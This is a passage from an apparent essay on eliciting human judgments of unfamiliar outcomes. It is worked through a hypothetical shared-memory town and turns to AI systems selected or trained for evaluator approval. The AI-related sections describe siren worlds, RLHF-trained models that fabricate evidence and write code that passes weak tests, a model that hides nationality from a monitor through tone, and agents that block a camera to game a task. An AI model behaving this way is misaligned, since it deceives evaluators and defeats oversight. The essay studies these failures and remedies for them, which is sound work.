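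The survey was also flawed because, besides the numbers, respondents read that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the survival of the species could reasonably have treated all three as small. Richard Carson, an economist who defends contingent valuation, also criticised the researchers for recruiting people in shopping malls instead of carefully interviewing a representative sample. Carson reviewed studies that varied the size of the good between groups and found that 31 of 35 showed statistically significant sensitivity to scope.

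This is strong evidence that people don't always ignore size, but a statistically significant result, even from a well-designed survey, doesn't always show that size affects their answers enough. A large enough survey could detect a difference between $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000, which is a 25% increase for a hundred times as many birds. Economists disagree about how large the increase should be, because people have other uses for their money and might value further birds less than the first few.

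### Whether preferences are constructed or discovered

These results could mean that people have definite preferences but report them badly, or that they have no preference about an unfamiliar thing until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever cues are available. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued for a version of the second view in 2003. They asked students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would pay that price for items such as a cordless keyboard or a box of chocolates, and then give the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

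Ariely and colleagues also played participants an unpleasant noise, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked everyone for the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. On average, the 50-cent group demanded about 60 cents and the 10-cent group about 40. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because people's answers were consistent with each other but their overall level depended on an irrelevant number.

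The participants had heard the noise and knew what it was like, but they didn't know how to turn that experience into a price. Evaluators could have the same difficulty turning their opinion of the town into a number from 1 to 7, even if they learned exactly what the mornings were like. Someone who starts at 3 might rate every version of the town two points lower than someone who starts at 5, even though both rank the versions in the same order.

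The evidence from prices is weaker than it once looked. When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment, they found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Irrelevant numbers affect factual estimates much more reliably. Klein and colleagues had people estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a figure that was far too high or far too low, and found effect sizes between 1.17 and 2.42. Everest has a definite height, so an answer's sensitivity to an irrelevant number doesn't show that there is no true answer. Someone could have a real preference about the town and still estimate it badly.

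The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but learn what they are through practice, feedback and incentives to choose carefully. List's research on sports memorabilia supports this. People who receive one of two similarly valuable items usually refuse to swap it for the other, apparently because they already have it. List found that inexperienced collectors rarely swapped, but experienced ones did so nearly half the time, about what one would expect if the item they received first didn't affect their choice.

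But practice doesn't always help. Ariely and colleagues had participants bid against one another for the chance to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with different numbers still bid different amounts. Agreement among evaluators who discuss the town might similarly reflect where the discussion began. Traders also learn by owning what they buy and living with their mistakes, which nobody can yet do with the implant. Workshops that give people time and information before asking for a value are one attempt to supply some of the missing practice.

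Both views are probably partly right. Most people have firm preferences about loneliness, theft and gossip, developed over many years. They are less likely to have a settled view of how much privacy they would give up for how much company, because ordinary life rarely presents that trade in such an extreme form. Their reasons and rankings therefore seem safer to trust than the exact numbers they assign.

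### How bad human extinction would be

Human extinction is an extreme case of an unfamiliar outcome. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Someone who picks the last two thinks extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing everyone.

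Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the American ones found extinction uniquely bad. Other groups answered altered versions of the question.

| Version | Share finding extinction uniquely bad, UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Participants receive a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
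| Any surviving humanity has a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were significant except the American one for sterilisation. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that the thought of billions of deaths draws attention away from the future. The version with a very good future adds new information, so it isn't surprising that people changed their answers. The reminder is more interesting because it contained only what a careful reader could have worked out from the original, that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived and none if everybody died.

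By the definition above, the reminder produced a framing effect, but it may also have improved people's judgment by drawing their attention to something they had overlooked. The instruction to remember the long-term consequences was in bold type, though, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Half the British participants who received the reminder still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. They may not have been mistaken, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it matters that future people never exist.

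Comparison seems to affect these judgments too. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of Americans in one survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When Americans in another survey ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The ranking is probably a better guide to what people would give up, because agreeing with a statement that mentions no alternatives requires no trade-off.

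In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median answer was 20%, but 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. The comparison may have helped them grasp the difference in size, or they may simply have been keeping their answers consistent, since it would be odd to require a higher risk for the whole world than for one city. The two groups then gave extinction almost the same priority over other social issues, which gives some support to the second explanation.

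The town's description stops after two years, so a similar reminder could matter there. No child has grown up with the implant by then, but in twenty years some adults may never have had a day that only they remembered. A developer could ask some evaluators to consider the next generation, without suggesting whether it would be better or worse off, and compare their ratings with those of evaluators who weren't asked.

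### Four checks on a rating of the town

A developer can check for framing effects by giving randomly chosen groups opposite versions of the description. The writer has to make sure the versions are equivalent. "Nine in ten residents say they would not go back" does not mean that one in ten would, because some of those 400 people may be undecided or may not have answered. That sentence should stay the same in both versions unless the survey's full results are available.

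To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two groups at the usual significance level, each group needs about 16σ²/Δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If σ is 1.5, detecting a half-point difference takes about 144 people per group. With only a few evaluators, it is more practical to show each of them both versions and ask them to explain any change in their answers. But they may resist changing an answer they have just given, and they may have no deeper view that resolves the inconsistency. Gaines recounts Kahneman's story that when Tversky pointed out this inconsistency to public-health officials, they responded with "embarrassed silence".

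Side-by-side comparison can show which facts evaluators are neglecting. Suppose a second version of the town lets residents withhold any day they like, but loneliness there has fallen by only a tenth. When each evaluator sees just one version, the second might be rated higher, because the value of keeping a secret is easy to appreciate. Evaluators who see both might prefer the first, because its fall in loneliness, by half, is obviously much larger. The reversal would suggest that those who saw one version had not known how to judge the loneliness figure. It would not show that the fall in loneliness is worth the loss of privacy, so evaluators should explain their judgments.

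Evaluators also need familiar cases to compare the town with. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* explains that people judging one option on its own tend to compare it with whatever comes to mind as average for its category. They might compare a house with a friend's house, but the town with a film about mind control. A developer could instead have evaluators first rate an ordinary town of 4,000 people, a village where everybody knows everybody's business, and a town where a befriending service has cut loneliness by a tenth. The exam study suggests including cases close to the best and worst plausible ones, as well as an average one. Since these cases could also act as arbitrary starting points, a second group should receive a different set. If the town's rating differs by two points between the groups, the rating mostly reflects the choice of examples.

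Finally, the developer can vary the quantities, for example by telling separate groups that loneliness has fallen by 10%, 50% or 90%. If the groups give the same average rating, they are probably not using the figure. Showing all three figures to one person is an easier test to pass, because people can keep their answers consistent without knowing how much a given fall is worth.

Changing the number of towns requires a different question, because a seven-point scale has little room for an outcome a hundred times as large. Evaluators could say how many lonely people the befriending service would have to help to do as much good as the implant programme. If they answer 500 people for one town and 600 for a hundred such towns, they have probably ignored the number of towns. The second answer need not be exactly a hundred times the first, though, because someone who dislikes the implant can move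 away from one town but would find it harder to escape if every town in the region had the programme.

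## When descriptions are selected because evaluators approve of them

An evaluator who reads an honest description may still overrate or underrate the outcome if it is hard to imagine. An AI system might instead draft 10,000 programmes, predict how evaluators would rate each one, and submit the town with shared memories because it came top. Even if the text is the same word for word, evaluators' mistakes now affect which description they read, because one they overrate is more likely to come top than one they underrate.

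Developers can select for approval by having a model write N answers and keeping the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-N. RLHF has a similar but more gradual effect through training. A system could also settle on a plan and then search only for the most appealing way to describe it.

### Siren worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered the extreme case, in which a search covers every possible future and people choose the one that looks best on inspection. Inspection here includes everything they might do to check a future, such as asking follow-up questions, reading summary statistics and devising clever ways to find out what is really going on. His argument runs roughly as follows:

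1. Any inspection is much simpler than the future it examines, so it misses a great deal.
2. Some possible futures are therefore irresistible in every way the inspection covers and terrible in ways it misses. Armstrong calls these siren worlds.
3. An unrestricted search will come across them.
4. Even without hidden horrors, a future devoted entirely to impressing inspectors will outscore one devoted to being good. Armstrong calls these marketing worlds.
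5. So the future with the highest score is probably not a good one.

Armstrong supports the second step by imagining a malicious superintelligence that can only propose futures and must honestly carry out whichever one people approve. It would design a siren world and propose that. If it could design one, siren worlds are possible, and a wide enough search can find one that nobody designed.

Armstrong's fourth step answers the objection that good futures should be more common than siren worlds among the high scorers, because a siren world needs a lot of machinery to hide its misery. People in a good future don't spend their days announcing that they are happy in case somebody is watching, so a future in which they do will look better to evaluators. In the town, nine in ten residents say they would not go back. A programme that pressured residents to say so could raise that to ten in ten.

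This step requires a conflict between what inspectors check and what they don't. If a town could have perfect scores for loneliness and burglary without giving up anything else, selecting for high scores would favour neither sacrificing privacy nor protecting it. A conflict does seem likely at the extreme, where the last small gain in apparent contentment probably requires giving up something else. But we can't tell from the argument how wide a search must be before this matters. Adding more checks afterwards doesn't avoid the problem, because the search will then favour futures that pass those checks too.

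### How selection inflates a score

In a simple model, the true value of each outcome, v, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator's score is s = v + e, where the error e is independent of v and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The scores then have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.

The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.24, so the best-scoring description scores about 3.85 × 2.24 = 8.6. Only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from true value, so an outcome with score s has an expected true value of s/5. For the best-scoring description, this is about 1.7, and the other 6.9 points are error. An evaluator who made no errors would have picked an outcome worth about 3.9.

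Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The evaluator's errors average zero across the 10,000 descriptions, but the winner's error averages nearly 7, even though nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

In this model, the selected outcome tends to be worse than its score suggests, but selection does no harm. The outcome is still much better than a random one, with only about a 3% chance of being worse than average, and a wider search improves it further. An evaluator who knows how the system chose the description can also correct the score by dividing it by five.

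That reassurance depends on the errors being normally distributed, because a normal distribution produces very few extreme errors. Suppose instead that one description in 1,000 is a siren, whose true value averages −5 but whose score averages 20. The other descriptions are unchanged, and the spread around the sirens' averages is the same as before. The table gives the expected results for the winner.

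| Descriptions searched | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, no errors | True value, one siren in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | −2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 | −4.3 |

A search of 10 descriptions will rarely include a siren, but a search of 10,000 will include about ten, and one of them will win. A wider search can produce a worse winner even if sirens are merely overrated, with true values that average 0 like the rest. The winner of a search of 100 would then be worth about 1.0, and the winner of a search of 10,000 only about 0.7.

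Sirens are one example of a heavy-tailed error, meaning one that is extreme more often than a normal distribution would predict. If extreme errors are more common than outcomes of extreme value, error makes up a growing share of the score as scores rise, instead of staying at four-fifths. If outcomes of extreme value are more common, a very high score is good evidence of a very good outcome. Nobody knows which case applies to judgments of unfamiliar outcomes.

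The assumption that errors are independent of value also matters. If evaluators tend to overrate the worst outcomes, perhaps because those have the most flaws that a description can hide, value and error are negatively correlated. In the normal model, a correlation below −0.5 makes the selected outcome worse than one picked at random.

Averaging the judgments of four evaluators with independent errors would halve the standard deviation of the error and raise the winner's expected value from 1.7 to about 2.7. It would not remove the mistakes they all make, which a search can exploit just as easily.

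*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for how best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring of N answers, changes the frequency of a flaw. An answer is N × U^(N−1) times as likely to be selected as it would be in a single random draw, where U is the share of answers that score no higher. With N = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile is about 37 times as likely to be selected, while one in the middle has practically no chance. A flaw therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers.

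Strong selection can make a flaw more common even when flawed answers score lower on average. For example, raters might usually prefer an answer that corrects a user's mistake to one that agrees with it, but if a few agreeable answers get extremely high scores, strong selection can still make agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing, but developers can only penalize flaws they already know about.

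### Harms the text leaves out

A description can score too highly without containing anything false. The town's description doesn't mention whether residents can have the implant removed. The omission means little if an honest writer didn't think of removal, but it is a bad sign if the system chose the text for its score.

Suppose half of all such programmes allow removal, and selected descriptions mention removal 90% of the time when it is possible and 10% of the time when it is not (these figures are invented). An evaluator who finds no mention of removal should then be 90% confident that it is impossible. Selection favours descriptions that don't mention that removal is impossible, because evaluators charitably assume that any decent programme would allow it.

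Evaluators can at least ask about removal, but they have more trouble with harms that nobody has thought of. For example, on the morning after a death, neighbors will remember the bereaved family's day as clearly as their own, including how it felt. An evaluator who doesn't think of this can't lower the town's rating for it, and adding a second evaluator doesn't help if they miss it too.

The AI system may have planned for loneliness and burglary without considering grief, in which case it isn't hiding anything. Asking it what else evaluators should ask would help only if it knows what people would mind and answers honestly. Evaluators wanted its description checked because they couldn't assume either of these.

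Lang and colleagues prove a general result about evaluators who see only part of what happens. They compare a system trained to maximise how good its behaviour seems with one that maximises how good it is. If the evidence an evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, and neither system is also the best by the other's standard, the system trained on appearances must differ from the other in at least one of two ways. It may make evaluators overestimate its results more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Or it may make evaluators underestimate its results less while achieving worse results, which they call overjustification.

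Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's. In the town, the equivalent would be spending the counselling budget on surveys to prove how content residents are. The theorem doesn't show how large either effect will be. It also assumes that people's choices follow sensibly from their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

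### Models trained on human approval

The best-known experiment on this question is now mainly of historical interest, because it used small models and its set-up had serious flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

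Training made the models more convincing but barely more correct. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share that people misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In one version of the story task, when the model was wrong both before and after training, people approved its answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after. The trained model sometimes fabricated evidence from the story. On the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which were chosen to mimic people's quick checks. It learned to write faulty code that passed the evaluators' tests.

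Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, estimated that in 86 to 88% of training examples, the model received too little of the story to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, was given none of the story. Training of this kind can teach a model to write convincing answers but gives it little chance to learn to answer correctly.

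When they reran one version of the story task with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They found that the original set-up for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problems, but they did not rerun that task or repeat the human judgments. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was a deliberate part of the design.

The critique weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a developer would supply the full story. The flawed version is arguably closer to judging the town, because no evaluator or reward model has the town's full story. Even so, when Chandna and colleagues cut the story again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as its reward rose. The missing information prevented the model from learning to be correct, but it did not reliably produce the original decline.

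*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Paltering is a particular worry for outcome descriptions, because a description of the town could mislead even if every sentence in it were true, and checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch this.

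Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on several models and datasets. They found many questions on which the reward was higher for agreeing with a user's false belief, and the direction of this difference predicted whether optimisation would increase agreement. So there is good evidence that training on approval can amplify raters' mistakes, although the size of the effect depends heavily on what the raters and the reward model can check.

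### Selecting less strongly

Armstrong's own remedy was to search less. If good futures are rare but siren worlds are much rarer, a search of the right size will probably include a good future and no siren. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one future in a million is acceptable and one in a trillion is a siren. A search of ten million futures will almost certainly include an acceptable one, and has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a siren. Taking the first future that passes inspection is safer still, with about a 1 in a million chance of choosing a siren.

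He also suggested restricting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, for example, produce about 33 million possible futures. These are more likely to include a good one than 33 million futures picked at random, because people chose the decisions for their importance. But this fails if one of the decisions is whether to hand control to an AI that itself optimises for approval.

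In the siren example from the table, a region could pick at random from the 100 best-scoring descriptions out of 10,000. About ten of these would be sirens, so there is a 10% chance of a terrible result, but the expected true value is about 0.6, compared with −4.3 for the winner. Picking from the best 1,000 reduces the chance to 1% and gives an expected value of about 0.7. If there were no sirens, the same caution would lower the expected value from 1.7 for the winner to 1.2 for the best 100 and 0.8 for the best 1,000.

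Nobody knows how common sirens are, so a developer has to guess how strongly to select. The method also assumes that the 10,000 descriptions have not already been through selection. If RLHF has taught the system to write appealing descriptions, even one picked at random has been shaped by evaluators' approval. The developer would therefore have to limit selection during training too. RLHF usually does this by including a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

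### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Developers could instead keep using the ratings but treat each one as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened, as Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe each outcome by how strongly it has various features, and assume that a person's rating is the sum of the values of the features that person thinks are present.

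An evaluator who cares about company and exposure might rate outcomes on a scale where 0 is neutral. They give the town with shared memories +2 because they notice the company but don't realise that the neighbours can remember their memories too. They give a second town −1 after noticing both features. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can work out that company is worth +2 to them and exposure −3. The town with shared memories has both, so its corrected rating is −1. Ordinary RLHF would have kept the +2 and rewarded the system for not mentioning the exposure.

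The main condition for this to work is what Lang and Forré call completeness. Roughly, the evaluator must perceive combinations of features varied enough to determine the value of every combination that can really occur. Unless the developer already knows something about the evaluator's values, the evaluator must therefore notice each kind of harm at least sometimes. If they never notice exposure, their ratings fit a value of −3, 0 or +3 equally well, and the system may learn to seek exposure. Lang and Forré's example is a code reviewer who never spots a security flaw.

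Even if evaluators occasionally notice a harm, a developer may not be able to tell from their ratings how much it matters to them. If exposure and company always appear together and in equal amounts, the developer can learn only their combined value. The developer could fix this by showing evaluators a town with plenty of exposure and little company.

The developer also has to know what each evaluator believed. Lang and colleagues had earlier used toy examples with simulated evaluators whose beliefs were known exactly. Taking those beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. For real people, Lang and Forré suggest that a capable language model could supply the beliefs, perhaps if instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or that a developer could use an earlier, less capable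 version of the model. They call this speculative and did not test it.

Unfamiliar outcomes pose another problem, because the method corrects mistakes about which features are present but accepts the evaluator's rating of how bad each one is. An evaluator may understand that the neighbours will remember them and still have no idea how bad that is. The calculation will then apply their uninformed value of −3 to every town.

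### Approving one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn a long plan that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer can recognise as useful.

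For example, an AI system might recommend a small trial of the implant and choose the volunteers. Under ordinary training, it might learn to choose unusually sociable people because their favourable reports will lead to approval of the full programme. If the only reward for choosing volunteers depends on whether the official thinks the choice is sensible, the system no longer has an incentive to do this, even if the official would never have spotted the trick.

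Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Their method produced lower measured reward but better programs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve, and they thought this instruction might have affected how it learned.

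In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With step-by-step approval, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

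The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box so that they could push in both, while agents trained on single steps did not. The agents did worse when the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, but they could still do well without cheating if the researchers let them plan a little further ahead.

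The protection failed when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by letting a fixed copy of the decision-maker act on it, and the model again learned to encode nationality. Farquhar and colleagues have the same concern about hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see simulated consequences before rating.

The method also doesn't help when evaluators overrate a single action. This limitation is serious here because writing an outcome description can be a single action. If a system submits the best-scoring of 10,000 descriptions of the town, evaluators face all the problems of selection in one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. An official may be able to evaluate a month-long trial with twenty volunteers, but probably not the transformation of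 a town of 4,000.

Small steps also have a drawback. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system rewarded only for moves that made sense to its overseer would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues recommended their method for later systems whose plans people might be unable to check, not for the systems of early 2025. In the town's case, it seems reasonable to give up some brilliant but incomprehensible programmes to avoid disastrous ones that look just as good.

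### Deferring the large question

Taking small steps also lets evaluators postpone the final judgment. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center suggested that people need not decide now whether a distant future is good. They could instead ask whether a plan will keep people safe and able to learn, reflect and decide for themselves, and let those people make the next judgment. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, this gives real people the chance to become better informed.

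An evaluator of the town would then ask more familiar questions, such as whether the volunteers are healthy, can have the implant removed and are free to criticise the programme. A search has less error to exploit when evaluators know what they are judging. In the normal model, reducing the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.5 raises the winner's expected value from 1.7 to about 3.4.

Keeping options open can add a lot of value. In the earlier example, the programme has a 70% chance of being worth 4 and a 30% chance of being worth −8, for an average of 0.4. Suppose a trial would reveal which is true, but the delay reduces the value by 0.5. The region can then go ahead in the good case and stop in the bad one, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3.

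That calculation assumes people will still be able to judge the programme after the trial. If the implant makes every volunteer endorse the programme regardless of its effects, the region will always go ahead, and the trial will reduce the expected value to −0.1. The region could have people without implants make the decision, or ask volunteers again some time after removal. It would have to arrange this before the trial starts, since people whose preferences have changed may see no need for it.

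Evaluators also need truthful answers to the simpler questions. The report's central example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The camera may show the diamond in place because the system has protected it, or because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. The system may have information about which is true, but if it learned to answer questions by satisfying people who can see only the camera feed, it may instead report what they would conclude from the feed. Getting the system to report the information it has is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Lang and colleagues described as unsolved in 2024.

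Deferring the question therefore makes the evaluator's job easier, but a system selected for approval could still find plans in which volunteers only appear healthy and free to leave. A region can check some of this without relying on the system, for instance by having its own doctors examine the volunteers and by removing a few implants.

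## Using reports from people who have lived through the outcome

Volunteers in a trial of the implant could tell an evaluator what their mornings are like, which no medical examination can show. A surrogate report is one person's account of how an experience felt, which someone else can use to predict how it would feel to them. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) tested whether people predict their feelings more accurately with such reports than with their own imagination. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tried this because attempts to improve people's imagination had mostly failed. Someone who reports a present feeling doesn't have to foresee it, so the report avoids the errors behind the impact bias.

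The idea is much older than the experiments. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* quotes the 17th-century writer François de La Rochefoucauld, who advised people to find out how happy the owners of a thing are before setting their hearts on it (quotation reproduced in a blog post of the same name, Bownds, 2009). In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test for ranking pleasures. He considered one pleasure more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who had experienced both clearly preferred it, and not because they felt morally obliged to.

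Mill's competent judges must know both options. An adult resident of the town with shared memories qualifies, because they remember life without the implant, but a child who grew up with it does not. Mill argued that people who know the higher pleasures but settle for lower ones have lost the capacity to enjoy the higher. An evaluator who dislikes the town could dismiss its contented residents in the same way, as people who can no longer appreciate privacy. The test therefore needs an independent way to tell who has lost a capacity and who has just changed their mind.

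### A stranger's rating against a description

In Gilbert's first experiment, 33 women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men, and the analysis of forecasts covered 25 of them. Some women saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his hometown and favourite film. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, and then saw the information she had missed before meeting him. Time (2009) reports that the women who had relied on a stranger's rating made errors 49% smaller than those who had relied on the photograph and profile.

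National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes a second experiment, this time about an unpleasant event. In it, 88 students wrote a story that a peer would supposedly use to sort them into one of three personality types. Half of them read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel if they got the worst one. The other half made the same prediction knowing only how one other student had felt about getting it. The researchers then gave everybody the worst type. Prediction errors were 63% smaller among students who had relied on the other student's reaction than among those who had read the descriptions.

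Few participants believed this would work. Three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have helped them predict more accurately, and 84% thought a profile would do so for a future date with a different man.

The 49% figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 25 forecasts. The profile was also a weak comparison, since knowing a man's favourite film does little to help predict what five minutes of conversation with him will be like. An outcome description usually contains more of the relevant information, so it might do better against a stranger's report than the profile did.

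According to Gilbert's paper, another person's report predicts someone's reaction better than imagination does only if people react similarly and are bad at imagining their own reactions. Suppose people's enjoyment of something varies with a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100. If someone forecasts their own enjoyment using the rating of one randomly chosen stranger, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √2 × 15, or about 21 points, because the forecaster and the stranger both differ from the average. With the average rating of three strangers, the error is about 17. It never falls below 15, however many strangers they ask, because the forecaster still differs from the average. A person whose imagination is typically wrong by 18 points should therefore trust it over one stranger's rating but not over the average of three.

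An evaluator judging for other people is in a better position. If they want to know how the town's 4,000 residents feel on average, their own peculiarities don't matter. The average of 25 randomly chosen residents will typically be off by only 3 points, provided the 25 report honestly and independently.

Later experiments support a more qualified version of Gilbert's claim. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) found that a stranger's reaction is sometimes a better guide than a description, and sometimes as good as a friend's reaction. *Word-of-mouth and the forecasting of consumption enjoyment* (He and Bond, 2013) asked 165 students to predict how much they would enjoy one-minute music clips, using another student's rating, written comments or both. The table gives the average error on a 100-point scale.

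| Information from the other student | Error when tastes were similar | Error when tastes differed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 9 | 32 |
| Comments | 15 | 19 |
| Both | 14 | 24 |

Part of this pattern is built into the method. He and Bond measured similarity by how close the two students' ratings of the same clip were, so copying the other's rating was bound to work well when they agreed and badly when they didn't. But comments did much less harm when tastes differed, presumably because readers could see that the reviewer had liked something they would hate. Residents of the town will surely disagree about constant company, so an evaluator needs their reasons as well as their scores. In a related experiment with jellybeans, comments also made people more confident, but their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

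Shen (2016), in *Accidentally Bayesian*, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much one report should change a forecast. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance they would like living in the town, and a resident whose tastes match theirs 70% of the time reports liking it. The chance rises to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 37%. In Shen's experiments, people underestimated how similar the other person's tastes were to theirs, but gave the advice too much weight. These opposing errors often left their forecasts close to correct.

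### How much people discount a report

In Gilbert's experiments, people who received a report knew almost nothing else. But an evaluator who reads that nine in ten residents would not go back also reads a description of the implant. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) examined this more realistic case in five studies.

The first study asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine that a doctor had diagnosed them with an illness and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten patients with kidney disease had given an average rating of 6.5. Participants who read only a description of kidney disease and dialysis predicted 3.83 on average. Those who saw only the patients' rating, without the name of the disease, predicted 5.69. Those who saw both predicted 4.36, so adding the rating to the description closed only about a fifth of the gap between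 the participants' predictions and the patients' rating.

The students might already have had strong views about kidney disease, so the researchers repeated the study with an invented illness called piciloma, which causes occasional headaches and shivers. They also varied the rating patients had supposedly given and how many patients had given it.

| What students learned | Prediction if patients averaged 3 | If 5 | If 7 |
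|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 patients | 3.95 | 4.78 | 5.85 |
| Average of 10 patients, plus a description | 4.59 | 5.01 | 5.42 |
| Average of 1,000 patients | 4.01 | 5.07 | 5.97 |

Raising the patients' average by 4 points raised students' predictions by 1.9 points without the description and by 0.8 with it, so students gave the report about half the weight they could have without the description and about a fifth with it. Some caution about an average of ten patients is reasonable, but students gave almost the same weight to an average of 1,000, which deserves far more trust. Individuals can also expect to differ from the average patient, but those differences should mostly cancel out across a large group.

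People may discount reports because they think of themselves as special. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* repeated an earlier experiment on that belief and confirmed it only when different people judged themselves and others, not when the same people judged both. In another of Walsh and Ayton's studies, students weighed a report about equally whether they were predicting for themselves or for someone close to them.

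None of the students developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton could measure accuracy only indirectly, by treating the patients' 6.5 as the right answer. This assumes that the students, whose average age was 21, would react to dialysis as the patients had and would use the scale in the same way. The claim that people should give reports more weight depends on this assumption, but the finding that they give them little weight does not.

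A developer can avoid some of the discounting by not asking evaluators to predict what a survey has already measured. Evaluators could take the residents' average happiness as given and judge only what the survey did not measure, such as whether a fair process led to the programme. But this makes the survey's quality crucial, and it is sensible to discount the survey if the AI system chose which residents to ask.

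### Patients and the public

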